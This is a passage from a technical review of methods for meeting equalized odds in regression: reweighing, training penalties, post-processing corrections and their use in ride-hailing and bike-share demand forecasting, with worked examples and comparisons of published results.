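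(0.6 × 800) / (0.36 × 800 + 96) = 1.25.

The disadvantage is that a few unusual districts dominate the training. A low-demand district gets a weight of 0.57 if it has 60 trips, 4.2 if it has 100 and about 28 if it has 120. By the usual formula for weighted samples, 1,000 weighted districts carry about as much information as 70 unweighted ones.

Xi and Yu prove that a reweighted model meets equalized odds on its training data if the features are independent of the sensitive attribute given the outcome. In that case, the weights remove the model's dependence on the attribute, so deleting the attribute from the inputs would work equally well.

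The districts don't satisfy the assumption, but reweighing works for them because their distributions are normal, with the same variances in both groups. Suppose instead that the features explained 60% of the variation in demand within one group and 30% within the other, and that the model fitted each group separately. At a true demand of 100 trips, the reweighted forecasts would average 95 in the first group and 89 in the second.

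Xi and Yu tested reweighing with linear regression on two real data sets. The law-school data cover 22,407 students, and the model predicts first-year grades from admission test scores, family income and other features. The sensitive attribute is race, Black or white. The Communities and Crime data cover 1,994 American communities, and the model predicts the rate of violent crime. The sensitive attribute is a racial group's share of the population, a continuous variable. The table gives averages over 20 random splits, with the violation of equalized odds measured by Ĉ, the information measure based on linear regressions.

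| Method | Squared error, law school | Violation, law school | Squared error, crime | Violation, crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.205 |
| Berk and colleagues | 0.075 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.055 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 0.075 | 0.016 | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| Narasimhan and colleagues | 0.073 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.077 |
| Reweighing, neighbor counts | 0.074 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
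| Reweighing, bell curves | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.025 | 0.013 |

On the crime data, reweighing removes about 94% of the measured violation and lowers the share of variation that the model explains from 63% to about 53%. If the software conditions on the outcome, as the general formula for Ĉ requires, the partial correlation between forecast and racial share falls from 0.58 to about 0.15, so some dependence remains.

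The independence assumption probably doesn't hold for these data. Romano and colleagues trained ordinary models on the data without race as an input, and a test of equalized odds still gave small p-values. The models would have passed if the other features had been independent of race given the crime rate. So the improvement is an empirical result that the theorem does not explain.

Xi and Yu acknowledge that the three rival methods in the table are designed for other criteria. They describe their own method as the first designed specifically for equalized odds in regression, but this claim overlooks penalties that other researchers published in 2019 and 2020. The table does not show whether reweighing is better than those penalties.

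Errors in the density estimates also make reweighing less effective. In simulated data on jump heights, reweighing reduced the violation for sex from 0.089 to 0.002 with the true densities, but only to 0.008 with estimated densities.

Other pre-processing methods change the features instead of the weights. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* transforms the data so that a model trained on it makes fairer predictions, and it has a version for equalized odds. Ni and Huo developed their kernel statistic for learning such transformed features.

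### Penalizing violations during training

In-processing methods usually add a fairness penalty to the training loss:

total loss = prediction error + λ × violation.

The developer chooses the weight λ according to how much accuracy they are willing to give up. A very large λ can push the model towards predicting the same value for everyone, which satisfies equalized odds but is useless. The methods differ mainly in how they measure violations of equalized odds during training.

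Mary and colleagues measure it by maximal correlation. Searching through all transformations at every training step would be slow, so they penalize an upper bound that they can estimate from the small batches of cases used to train neural networks. One such bound, at a given outcome y, is the chi-squared divergence

∫∫ p(ŷ, a | y)² / (p(ŷ | y) p(a | y)) dŷ da − 1,

which is never smaller than the square of the maximal correlation. With two groups, the two are equal. The attribute can stay continuous, which avoids threshold effects. If a developer instead split communities at 10% Black residents, the penalty would treat communities with 9% and 11% as different and those with 11% and 90% as the same.

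Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Neural Réyni Minimization for Continuous Features*, estimate a similar bound with a neural network. In their other approach, a second network searches for the transformations directly. Their stated aim is to make predictions independent of the attribute, so the penalty would need to condition on the outcome before it could be used for equalized odds.

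*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), by Brian Hu Zhang, Blake Lemoine and Margaret Mitchell, uses a second model, the adversary, in place of a formula. While the main model learns to predict the outcome, the adversary learns to guess the sensitive attribute. For demographic parity, the adversary gets only the main model's prediction. For equalized odds, it also gets the true outcome, so the prediction helps the adversary only if it reveals something about the attribute that the outcome does not.

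In the districts example, an adversary given only the true demand predicts the group correctly 84% of the time. Adding the calibrated forecast raises this to 90%, while adding the repaired forecast leaves it at 84%.

Let L_P be the main model's loss and L_A the adversary's. At each step the main model moves against the direction

∇L_P − (projection of ∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A,

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the main model's parameters. Subtracting the projection removes any part of the step that would help the adversary, and the last term makes the adversary's task harder. The method works for continuous outcomes and attributes. But it can only remove violations that the adversary is able to detect, and Romano and colleagues found that adversarial training needs delicate tuning.

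### Matching real and resampled attributes

Romano and colleagues also train against an opponent, but theirs has a different task. Their method relies on the resampled attribute Ã, which their test also uses. Equalized odds holds exactly when (Ŷ, A, Y) and (Ŷ, Ã, Y) have the same joint distribution. A developer can therefore make the model fairer by making these two sets of triples harder to tell apart. The objective is to choose the model f that minimizes

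(1 − λ) × average of ℓ(Yᵢ, f(Xᵢ)) + λ × D((Ŷ, A, Y), (Ŷ, Ã, Y)),

where ℓ is the prediction loss and D is any measure of the difference between two samples. Romano and colleagues base D on a classifier, the discriminator, which tries to tell real triples from resampled ones. Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a new Ã for every training case from the estimated distribution of A given Y.
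2. Update the discriminator for several steps, so that it gets better at separating real from resampled triples.
3. Update the predictive model for the same number of steps, so that it predicts the outcome well and also misleads the discriminator.

To make training more stable, they also penalize the squared difference between cov(Ŷ, A) and cov(Ŷ, Ã) in the third step. The two covariances are equal when equalized odds holds. For the calibrated district forecast, the covariance is 400 with the real group averages and about 330 with resampled ones. For the repaired forecast, it is 300 with both.

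The first version of the paper, whose figures differ slightly from the published ones, applied the method to the earlier simulation with a 90% majority. The outcome is three times the first feature plus noise in the majority, and the second feature replaces the first in the minority. Both models are linear and do not use group membership.

| Model | Error, majority | Error, minority | Error, everyone | p-value |
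|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.79 | 4.96 | 2.29 | 0.001 |
| With the penalty | 3.35 | 3.07 | 3.33 | 0.452 |

The penalty reduces the minority's root mean squared error by more than a third but nearly doubles the majority's. Part of that increase is avoidable. The simulation is symmetric, so a model that gives both features the same weight meets equalized odds exactly. The best such weight is 2.7, which gives an error of 3.02 in both groups.

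Most of the remaining loss of accuracy comes from withholding the group from the model. A model given the group could use the right feature for each person and meet equalized odds exactly, with an error of 1 in both groups, which is the size of the noise. A developer who faces a large loss of accuracy should therefore check whether the law allows the sensitive attribute as an input before attributing the loss to equalized odds.

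Romano and colleagues also compared the three penalties on real data, using both linear models and neural networks. The 2016 Medical Expenditure Panel Survey has data on 15,656 people, and the task is to predict how much medical care each person uses. The sensitive attribute is race, white or non-white. In Communities and Crime, the two groups are the 784 communities where more than 10% of residents are Black and the other 1,210 communities. Race was not an input in either task.

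All three penalties brought the predictions closer to equalized odds but raised the typical error slightly above that of ordinary models. The resampling method was a little more accurate than the other two, an improvement the paper calls moderate. Accuracy fell much more on a four-class task, ranking applications to nursery schools, where models trained with any of the penalties that appeared to achieve equalized odds made considerably more mistakes than ordinary models.

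Romano and colleagues found it hard, for every method, to automate the search for settings that gave both accuracy and approximate fairness, and did part of it by hand. Besides the penalty's weight, the developer has to choose settings such as the number of training rounds and how long the two models take turns. For the regression tasks, the ranges they list allow 540 combinations for their own method, 288 for the maximal-correlation penalty and 1,800 for the adversary that guesses the attribute. A developer with new data would have to repeat this search, so small differences between the methods may partly reflect who tuned them.

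None of these penalties guarantees equalized odds. Romano and colleagues note that no known method can certify that a real-valued predictor meets the criterion exactly, or put a precise bound on its violation. They suggest reporting a prediction interval with each forecast, built to contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time in each group. This coverage guarantee holds in finite samples, provided the cases are independent and come from the same distribution. The intervals show users how uncertain a forecast is for each group, but do not make the forecast fairer.

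### Several attributes at once

The difficulty of resampling several attributes together affects training as well as testing. If a poor estimate of their joint distribution gives the copies the wrong relationship with the outcome, the discriminator can recognize them without using the predictions. This does more harm than a weakened penalty would, because the model is penalized however fair it is and may change its predictions for no good reason.

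Lai and Guan's FairICP uses the same training loop but replaces the resampled attributes with the permuted copies from their test. In simulations with 500 training cases and one, five or ten attributes, FairICP performed almost as well as a version given the true distributions. The resampling method fell further behind as the number of attributes grew.

Lai and Guan also trained neural networks on the Communities and Crime dataset, first with the share of Black residents as the only sensitive attribute and then with the shares of Black, Hispanic and Asian residents together. The results in the table are averages over 100 random splits and come from the latest version of the paper, which appeared at a 2025 conference. They measure the violation of equalized odds by the kernel partial correlation.

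| Method | Squared error, one share | Violation, one share | Squared error, three shares | Violation, three shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.340 | 0.130 | 0.340 | 0.259 |
| FairICP | 0.386 | 0.016 | 0.418 | 0.054 |
| Resampled attributes | 0.402 | 0.023 | 0.621 | 0.058 |
| Maximal correlation | 0.386 | 0.026 | 0.596 | 0.068 |

With one share, the errors of the three fairness methods differ little compared with the variation between splits. With all three shares, the two older methods have errors more than 40% higher than FairICP's at similar levels of violation. This is good evidence that permutation helps when there are several continuous attributes.

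The comparison is somewhat unfair to maximal correlation, because Mary and colleagues did not explain how to apply their penalty to several attributes at once. Lai and Guan averaged the coefficients for the separate attributes, which can miss a violation that appears only when the attributes are combined. FairICP has no clear advantage when the attributes are simple. On a yes-or-no income task with sex and race as the attributes, an earlier method by Agarwal and colleagues had a violation of 0.005, compared with 0.010 for FairICP, with almost the same error rate.

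### Adjusting a finished model

A developer who cannot retrain a model, for example because a supplier owns it, can adjust its predictions instead. Recent work on this kind of post-processing for regression mostly aims at demographic parity, which is much easier to achieve this way than equalized odds. The developer finds where a prediction ranks within its own group and replaces it with the value at the same rank in a distribution common to all groups, which requires no outcome data.

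*Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) concludes that practitioners can concentrate on improving ordinary regression and add demographic parity afterwards. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) also adjusts the output of an ordinary model, using a second sample that need not include outcomes. *Post-processing for Fair Regression via Explainable SVD* (2025) modifies a layer of a trained neural network. In one set of results on law-school data, stronger settings reduced the gap between the groups' distributions of predictions from 0.277 to 0.237 but raised the squared error from 0.067 to 0.088.

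Such methods can move predictions further from equalized odds. Matching ranks would change the calibrated district forecast to 80 + S, which reverses and widens the gap between the groups.

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) proposes a procedure that seems closer to equalized odds. It divides a third variable into intervals and matches the groups' predictions within each one. The remaining unfairness, as the paper measures it, shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the sample size. But to adjust a new forecast, the operator has to know which interval the case belongs to. For equalized odds, the third variable would be the outcome, which is still unknown when the operator needs the forecast.

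Ţifrea and colleagues avoid this problem by learning a correction from past cases whose outcomes are known. The new forecast is

f_fair(x) = f_base(x) + T(x),

where f_base is the finished model and T is a simple function of the features. With squared error, T minimizes the average of T(x)² plus λ times a fairness penalty. Any penalty from in-processing will do.

The objective penalizes distance from the old forecasts instead of distance from the outcomes. For linear regression, both objectives lead to the same model at every λ if the base model minimizes squared error, because the error of any other linear model then equals the base model's error plus the average squared difference between their forecasts. Ţifrea and colleagues prove a corresponding result for generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, and rely on experiments for neural networks. On Communities and Crime,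 with the penalty of Mary and colleagues, correcting a finished model gave a trade-off between error and equalized odds similar to that of training a new one. Ţifrea and colleagues describe their method as the first post-processing method that can handle a continuous sensitive attribute.

Keeping the correction separate lets the developer try a different λ or criterion by retraining only the correction. It also helps when few people have disclosed their race or age, because only the penalty needs cases with known attributes and outcomes.

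Ţifrea and colleagues also stress that their method does not need the sensitive attribute when it makes a forecast. This is convenient, but it can rule out the correction that is needed. For the districts, the right correction is

T = 0.25S − 0.25m + 20,

which depends on the group average m. An operator who has only S cannot meet equalized odds with any linear forecast except a constant. In practice other features often reveal the group, and the correction then uses them as substitutes.

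Zhao and Ng (2026), in *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction*, blend the finished model with a simpler one:

f(x) = α(x) × f_base(x) + (1 − α(x)) × f_simple(x),

where the weight α(x), between 0 and 1, can vary from case to case. The result always lies between the two models' forecasts, which prevents extreme corrections. The method accepts other fairness penalties, but for regression Zhao and Ng tested only demographic parity, so its value for equalized odds is unknown.

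### How comparable the results are

Much of the evidence for regression comes from the Communities and Crime dataset, which Romano and colleagues, Lai and Guan, Xi and Yu, and Ţifrea and colleagues all used. It covers fewer than 2,000 communities, which is small for neural networks, and success on it is weak evidence that a method will work on data with a different structure. Xi and Yu also tried reweighing on 5,500 photographs of faces rated for attractiveness, but the ordinarily trained model violated equalized odds so little that there was hardly anything to correct.

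Even on the same data, the results are hard to combine. Romano and colleagues split the communities into two groups at 10% Black residents, whereas Lai and Guan use continuous shares. The papers also put the crime rate on different scales. In Xi and Yu's experiment with a continuous share, reweighing raises squared error by 20 to 25%. FairICP raises it by 14% with one share and 23% with three. These increases are similar, but the models and measures of violation differ, so they do not show that the methods are equally good.

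Researchers often judge a method by a measure that also helped them set it up. Xi and Yu chose the width of their bell curves by Ĉ on the training data and then reported Ĉ as a main result. Ĉ detects only linear dependence, so reweighing could leave large differences in spread that Ĉ would not show. It is somewhat reassuring that their other two measures, which use classifiers, also improved. Romano and colleagues chose settings partly by their own test. Lai and Guan's evidence is stronger in this respect because they did not use kernel partial correlation to train their model, although they did use it to select models with similar violations.

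A more useful experiment would run reweighing, the three penalties, FairICP and the additive correction on the same splits of several data sets. It would compare them on a measure that none of them uses in training, and on the gap between groups in the units of the outcome. It should also include the linear correction that Woodworth and colleagues derived in 2017, which needs only a few variances and covariances. Romano and colleagues, Xi and Yu, and Lai and Guan all left it out of their comparisons on real data, so nobody knows how much the more elaborate methods improve on it. The linear correction is a sensible first method to try for an operator with one sensitive attribute.

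## How demand forecasting has adapted the criterion

Ride-hailing and bike-sharing companies forecast how many trips will start in each part of a city, often an hour ahead. According to *FairST*, ride-hailing companies use these forecasts to direct drivers to busy areas, and bike-share operators use them to decide where to truck bikes. If the forecast for an area is too low, too few vehicles arrive and people there make fewer trips. The next model is trained on those trips and may forecast even fewer.

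In this research, each case is one area in one hour. The outcome is the number of trips that started there, and the sensitive attribute describes the residents, for example the percentage who are Black. Many people who start a trip downtown live somewhere else, so fairness between areas is only a rough guide to fairness between riders.

### Equal forecasts per head

An Yan and Bill Howe did not use equalized odds in 2019 because they thought it applied only to discrete classes. They had two better reasons for wanting a new criterion. Most earlier criteria for regression needed categories, but an area has a percentage of white residents rather than a single race. Areas with more people also tend to need more vehicles, so Yan and Howe wanted to compare demand per head.

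They label each area as advantaged or disadvantaged, for instance by whether its white share is above the city's average. The region-based fairness gap is then

RFG = (Σ₊ ŷᵢ / Σ₊ pᵢ) − (Σ₋ ŷᵢ / Σ₋ pᵢ),

where ŷᵢ is the average hourly forecast for area i, pᵢ is its share of the city's population, and Σ₊ and Σ₋ run over the advantaged and disadvantaged areas. Each term is the number of trips per hour the whole city would make at that group's rate. A second version, the individual-based gap, does without labels. In an area that is 65% white, it credits 65% of the forecast trips to white residents. The absolute value of either gap, after scaling, serves as a fairness penalty in training.

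Neither gap conditions on actual demand. Both apply demographic parity to average forecasts per head, so a perfect forecast can still have a gap. In Yan and Howe's data on 1.6 million bike trips in Seattle, the racial gap in actual trips was 112.6. Their model's forecasts had a gap of 83.1 without the penalty and almost zero with a strong penalty, which raised the average error by 15%, from 0.382 to 0.440 trips per square kilometer per hour. For 1.4 million ride-hailing trips in Austin, Texas, the gap in actual trips was 80.1. The penalty reduced the gap in forecasts from 76.3 to 0.3 and raised the error by 11%.

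The gap in actual trips seems to come from a few very busy parts of Seattle. Across all areas, the rank correlation between trips per person and the white share of residents was only 0.016. If these busy areas are downtown, many of the riders are visitors, so the gap is weak evidence about residents.

Yan and Howe also tried the pairwise penalty of Berk and colleagues, which gives more weight to pairs of areas with similar actual demand per head. They found it less effective, but they judged it by per-head gaps and by the correlation between forecasts and race. Neither measure allows for differences in actual demand, so a penalty that does will naturally do worse on them.

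### Equal percentage errors

Predicting whether a person will travel by car or by bus is a classification problem, so the usual error rates apply directly. In 2021, Yunhan Zheng, Shenhao Wang and Jinhua Zhao studied equality of opportunity for such predictions. This criterion conditions on the outcome because it compares people who actually made the same choice. *Fairness-enhancing deep learning for ride-hailing demand prediction* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the earlier work found disparities by race, income, medical condition and region in two travel surveys.

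Demand is a quantity, so the 2023 paper needed a different criterion. It compares groups of areas by their mean percentage error, which is the average of

(y − ŷ) / y

over all areas and hours with at least one trip. A positive value means that the forecasts are too low. The gap is the value for disadvantaged areas minus the value for the others, and the penalty is

|Σ zᵢ (y − ŷ) / y|,

where zᵢ is the area's standardized share of, say, Black residents.

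Zheng and colleagues connect equal percentage errors across groups to equalized odds. Suppose ten people in an area request a ride and the company sends one car for each request it forecast. If it forecast seven, three people get no ride, and the percentage error is 30%. If each request counts as a positive case, the 70% of requests that are met is a true positive rate, so groups with equal percentage errors have equal true positive rates.

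The argument works only if no forecast is too high, because a spare car in one area does not carry a passenger in another. It also requires every area to have the same number of requests. Suppose a group has two areas, one with 100 requests and a forecast of 50, and the other with 2 requests and a forecast of 3. The percentage errors are +50% and −50%, so the group's mean is zero, but only 52 of 102 people get a ride.

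The experiments used ride-hailing trips in Chicago from November 2018 to December 2019, in 175 areas of one square kilometer each, 73 of which had a Black majority. Zheng and colleagues trained an established neural network, Conv-LSTM, and their own SA-Net, which gives more weight to neighboring areas with similar populations.

| Network | Mean percentage error, Black areas | Mean percentage error, other areas | Gap (points) | Average error, all areas (trips) |
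|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-LSTM, no penalty | 35.0% | −1.1% | 36.1 | 6.36 |
| Conv-LSTM, strongest penalty | 5.2% | −3.2% | 8.4 | 6.37 |
| SA-Net, no penalty | 23.5% | −3.7% | 27.2 | 6.28 |
| SA-Net, strongest penalty | 12.4% | 1.2% | 11.1 | 6.23 |

In both the preprint and the published version, the networks forecast far too little demand for Black areas without the penalty. The penalty cuts the gap by 77% for Conv-LSTM and 59% for SA-Net in the preprint, while Zheng and colleagues report a 67% cut in the published version.

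Some of the improvement comes from errors that cancel out. With the strongest penalty, Conv-LSTM's forecasts for Black areas were too high after 6 p.m., which offset forecasts that were too low at other times. The overall error is also a poor guide to accuracy in Black areas, because they contribute only about 11% of it. In those areas, SA-Net without the penalty was off by 1.69 trips on average, while ARIMA, a much older statistical method, was off by 1.36.

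Zhang, Ke and Zhao (2023), in *Travel Demand Forecasting*, reject equal demand per head, since richer people may simply use ride-hailing more. They want forecasts to be equally accurate for every group, and they measure accuracy by the absolute percentage error,

e = |y − ŷ| / y.

Dividing by actual demand is meant to stop busy areas from dominating the comparison. The fairness gap is the average of e in disadvantaged areas minus its average in advantaged ones. The penalty covers several attributes at once through the multiple correlation coefficient,

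R = √(cᵀ Ω⁻¹ c),

where c lists the correlations of e with each attribute and Ω contains the correlations among the attributes. R is zero when e has no linear relationship with any of them.

The following results are for Conv-LSTM on 45 million ride-hailing trips in Chicago. The gaps are in percentage points, and a negative gap means the advantaged areas have larger errors.

| Penalty | Race | Education | Age | Income | Root mean squared error |
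|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 13.1 | 14.7 | 9.4 | 8.18 |
| Age only | 10.5 | −2.6 | −7.7 | 12.2 | 8.20 |
| All four attributes | 0.6 | −6.6 | −6.4 | 0.5 | 8.60 |

Correcting for age alone widened the gaps for race and income. In Austin, the income gap rose from 0.9 to 8.2 points. This is a good reason to correct for related attributes together, although the joint penalty overcorrects for education and age in Chicago.

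Zhang and colleagues also report that their penalty outperforms both of Yan and Howe's. The comparison is weak because they scored all the penalties by differences in percentage error, which only theirs targets, and ran the other penalties at the weight that had worked best for their method.

Both percentage criteria divide by actual demand, but neither compares areas that have the same demand, so neither conditions on it.

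### Patterns in the errors

In *Mitigating Spatial Disparity in Urban Prediction Using Residual-Aware Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, Zhuang, Guo and colleagues (2025) try to reduce racial disparities without training on data about race. They aim to break up clusters of neighboring areas whose forecasts are all too high or all too low, as measured by the residual, r = y − ŷ. Their network uses the current residuals to adjust how much neighboring areas influence one another, and a penalty discourages clusters. Because Chicago is heavily segregated, fewer clusters should also mean a smaller difference in errors between racial groups.

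To check this, they correlate the residuals with the minority share of the population (c₁) and the majority share (c₀), and combine the two correlations into

SDI = |c₁ − c₀| / (|c₁| + |c₀|) × √|c₁c₀|.

This scaled disparity index is flawed because it is zero whenever either correlation is zero, however large the other is. The problem matters less in a city where one share falls by about as much as the other rises.

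Zhuang and colleagues tested three versions of the method on each of four networks, using four months of Chicago ride-hailing data from 2019. They report an average 48% improvement in fairness for a 9% increase in error. The results varied widely. In one version the index fell from 0.316 to 0.007 with almost no loss of accuracy, while in another it fell from 0.337 to 0.056 and the average error rose by about a third.

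The 48% figure also somewhat overstates the improvement. It includes an average fall of 80% in Moran's I, a measure of clustering that is zero when errors have no spatial pattern. In several versions, Moran's I fell below zero, meaning that neighboring areas tended to have opposite errors, but the calculation still counts this as progress. Measured by distance from zero, the average improvement in clustering is about 54%.

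The index does not condition on actual demand. If residuals are uncorrelated with a group label, the average error is the same in both groups. The calibrated forecast for the bus districts had equal average errors but still differed by 16 trips between districts with equal demand.

In *FairDRL-ST*, Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2025) change the network's internal representation of the data instead of penalizing a measure of unfairness. They argue such penalties can overcompensate and make forecasts worse. Their network learns to split the representation into a sensitive part, which carries information about attributes such as race or income, and a non-sensitive part. An adversarial module works on the sensitive part.

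The design by Zhao and colleagues doesn't condition on actual demand either. If it succeeded completely, the non-sensitive part would contain no information about the residents, and forecasts based on that part alone would satisfy demographic parity. This generally conflicts with equalized odds when groups differ in actual demand. To satisfy equalized odds, the design would need to separate out only the information about residents that actual demand does not already contain. The adversarial method of Brian Hu Zhang and colleagues does this by giving the adversary the true outcome as an input.

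### New stations with no history

A bike-share operator that wants to expand has to forecast demand in places where bikes haven't been available to rent. Zhao and Luo (2026), in *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility*, present FairGIN, a network for making these forecasts. During training, it repeatedly hides the trip records of 15% of existing stations and learns to predict their demand from nearby shops, roads, taxi traffic and similar features.

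The fairness penalty is the difference in average forecast per person between richer and poorer neighborhoods, much as in Yan and Howe's work. It doesn't condition on actual demand. The table gives results for new stations in two cities. The most accurate rival was KITS, a method for forecasting in growing networks, and the fairest was Yan and Howe's model.

| | Average error, New York | Per-head gap, New York | Average error, Seattle | Per-head gap, Seattle |
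|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairGIN | 2.23 | 1.14 | 1.87 | 0.93 |
| KITS | 2.65 | 2.02 | 2.19 | 1.71 |
| Yan and Howe's model | 3.73 | 1.71 | 3.06 | 1.38 |

FairGIN does better on both measures. But unless we know the per-person gap in actual trips at these stations, we can't tell whether a smaller predicted gap is closer to it or further away.

Whether FairGIN counts as fair depends heavily on the criterion. Among 16 new stations in the New York system, its average error was 0.34 at the six in richer neighborhoods and 1.11 at the ten in the poorer group, so it would do badly on a test of equal accuracy. Five of those ten stations have no income record, and their errors are the largest, so the comparison is more informative about missing data than about income.

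### The same forecasts under each criterion

Two groups can have the same average forecast error even when areas with the same demand get very different forecasts. In an invented example, two groups of areas have equal populations. Quiet areas have 50 or 100 trips and busy areas have 100 or 200, with each value equally common within its group. An operator with no other information forecasts each group's average, which is 75 trips for every quiet area and 150 for every busy one.

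The percentage errors are then identical in both groups, with the forecast 50% too high half of the time and 25% too low the other half. But among areas with 100 trips, the forecast is 75 in the quiet group and 150 in the busy one. If vehicles are allocated by these forecasts, 25 people in each quiet area get no ride, while each busy area has 50 spare vehicles.

The table compares this forecast with a perfect one and with a forecast that equals 50 plus half of actual demand. Where it gives two figures, the first is for the quiet group.

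| Criterion | Group averages | Perfect forecast | Half of demand plus 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal forecasts per head | Fails (75, 150) | Fails (75, 150) | Fails (87.5, 125) |
| Equal mean percentage error | Passes (−12.5% in both) | Passes | Fails (−25%, +12.5%) |
| Equal absolute percentage error | Passes (37.5% in both) | Passes | Fails (25%, 12.5%) |
| Residuals uncorrelated with group | Passes | Passes | Fails |
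| Equalized odds | Fails | Passes | Passes |

None of the three error-based criteria can replace equalized odds, because the forecast based entirely on each area's group satisfies all of them, while an imperfect forecast that treats areas with equal demand equally fails them.

The absolute percentage error also ignores direction, so a model passes even if it forecasts 30% too little in every Black area and 30% too much everywhere else.

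### Percentages in quiet areas

In the Austin data that Zhang and colleagues used, a census tract averages 1.4 trips an hour. If the model forecasts two trips and one happens, the error is 100%, while an error of one trip in a downtown tract with 100 trips is only 1%. Criteria based on percentage error therefore depend heavily on the quietest areas.

A percentage error is undefined when actual demand is zero, so Zheng and colleagues leave out hours without any trips. For a quiet area, this removes many of the hours in which the forecast was too high but keeps those in which it was too low.

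Excluding hours with no trips can distort the measured error substantially. Suppose hourly trips in an area vary randomly around a constant average (a Poisson distribution), and the operator forecasts that average every hour. Over the hours with trips, the mean percentage error is +56% in an area that averages half a trip an hour, −15% in one that averages two, and −6% in one that averages 20. The forecasts are right on average, but they look much too low in the quietest area. The bias therefore depends on how quiet the areas are. This exclusion could explain part of the gap that Zheng and colleagues measured.

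Training on percentage errors also pushes forecasts down. If an area is equally likely to have one trip or three, the forecast with the smallest expected squared percentage error is 1.2, below the average of 2. Zheng and colleagues recognize that minimizing percentage errors tends to make forecasts too low where demand is low, but their training loss includes squared percentage errors with a weight of ten. Their fairness penalty may therefore partly be correcting a problem that the rest of the loss creates.

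A simple remedy is for an operator to add up trips before dividing, comparing each group's total forecast trips with its total actual trips over a month. Hours with no actual trips then count, and a quiet area has influence in proportion to its trips. Errors in different areas and hours can still cancel out, so it helps to report separately how many trips exceeded the forecast.

### Checking equalized odds on trip data

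Demand data are better suited to equalized odds than these substitutes suggest, because quiet areas often record the same small numbers of trips. The test period in the Chicago study by Zheng and colleagues covers about 347,000 combinations of area and hour. An auditor could compare the forecasts for Black areas with those for other areas across all combinations with exactly three trips, then do the same for four trips, and so on. None of the results described above includes such a comparison.

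Comparing areas at each level of demand would have limits. Probably only downtown areas reach several hundred trips an hour, so there may be no Black areas to compare them with at that level. A significance test would also have to treat the 175 areas as the independent units, since hours in the same area are not independent. But the average gap at each level of demand would be measured in trips, so a planner could interpret it directly.

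### Recorded trips and latent demand

The most fundamental objection to equalized odds in this field is that recorded trips do not measure latent demand, which is the number of people who would have traveled with adequate service. Trip records count only the people who traveled with the vehicles available, so they omit anyone who looked for a bike and found none. Yan and Howe say they use pickups as a proxy because there is no record of true demand.

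Suppose 80 people in each of two areas want a bike every morning, and the operator puts 80 bikes in one area and 40 in the other. The records show 80 trips and 40 trips. A model that forecasts exactly these numbers satisfies equalized odds because it matches the records perfectly, and its percentage error is zero in both areas. If the operator then supplies bikes according to the forecast, the second area gets 40 again. The next records will match the forecast too, so the shortage never appears in the data.

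Conditioning on recorded trips treats the second area like one where only 40 people want a bike. The percentage criteria have the same problem because they divide by recorded trips. Zheng and colleagues interpret their measure as the chance that a person who wants a ride fails to get one, but this is correct only if the records include everyone who wanted a ride.

The problem is probably serious where service is very uneven. Zhao and Luo report that the richest fifth of Manhattan neighborhoods has 22.8 bike-share stations per 10,000 residents, while the poorest fifth has 6.3. Low ridership in the poorest neighborhoods is therefore weak evidence that people there don't want to cycle.

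One reply is to assume that latent demand per head is the same in every group. Yan and Howe do this when they attribute differences in demand to access, advertising, technology and other social inequities. This makes the correction simple, but it treats the whole recorded difference as a shortage. In Seattle, the largest gap in actual trips was for age, at 160.1, compared with 112.6 for race. Equalizing forecasts per head would mean predicting as many bike trips per resident in areas with many residents over 65 as in younger areas, although some of that difference surely exists because older people are less likely to want to cycle.

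Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, treat differences in recorded demand largely as differences in behavior that the forecaster cannot control, and divide them out. This avoids sending vehicles where nobody wants them. But if an area was poorly served in the past, the forecasts preserve the shortage, even though their percentage accuracy is the same there as elsewhere.

A more ambitious reply is to estimate latent demand and put it in place of recorded trips. Equalized odds would then require

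Ŷ ⊥ A | D,

where D is latent demand. An operator could count app searches that ended without a booking. It could also treat the hours when a station ran out of bikes as showing only a minimum, since demand was at least as high as the number of trips. Both methods use evidence that trip counts omit.

They also miss people who have stopped opening the app because there are never any bikes nearby, and people without smartphones, who *FairST* points out cannot use these services at all. These omissions are likely to be largest in the worst-served areas, where the estimate matters most. Latent demand also has no single value, because it depends on the price and on how close the nearest bike is.

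Errors in estimating latent demand also affect the fairness test. Areas with the same estimate can differ in true latent demand, so an auditor may report a violation that does not exist. The same can happen when demand is sorted into bands.

FairGIN suggests that latent demand could also be inferred from similar places that already have good service. The main difficulty, which Zhao and Luo acknowledge, is that the busiest existing stations are often in richer areas with many shops and good transit, so a model may learn to predict little demand where shops and good transit are missing. The fairness penalty raises the forecasts for poorer neighborhoods, but the size of the increase is based on an assumption of equal demand per head, not on evidence about what people there want. Zhao and Luo also measure accuracy against later trips at the new stations, so their results do not show how well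 the model estimates latent demand.

An operator could get better evidence by changing the service. In the invented example, if the operator always sent 10% more bikes than it forecast, trips in the second area would rise to 44, then 48, and reach 80 in the eighth round. In the first area, the extra bikes would go unused, which would show that demand there was already met. An operator could run such trials in randomly chosen areas, but they cost money, and a short trial could underestimate latent demand because people may take months to change their habits.

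Until such evidence exists, an operator can leave the forecast as an unadjusted prediction of recorded trips and account for past shortages when deciding where to send vehicles. Zhao and Luo take a similar approach to choosing sites for new stations, ranking the candidates by forecast demand plus a fixed bonus for poorer neighborhoods. In New York, poorer neighborhoods made up 52% of the candidates but only 20% of the top ten by demand alone. The bonus raised their share of the top ten to 60%.

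Everyone can see a bonus and argue about its size, whereas planners cannot easily trace how a penalty inside the training loss changes the forecasts. But the size of the bonus has to be chosen carefully. Among the 16 candidate stations, ranking by demand alone already gave poorer neighborhoods six of the top ten places, close to their share of the candidates, and adding the same bonus gave them all ten.
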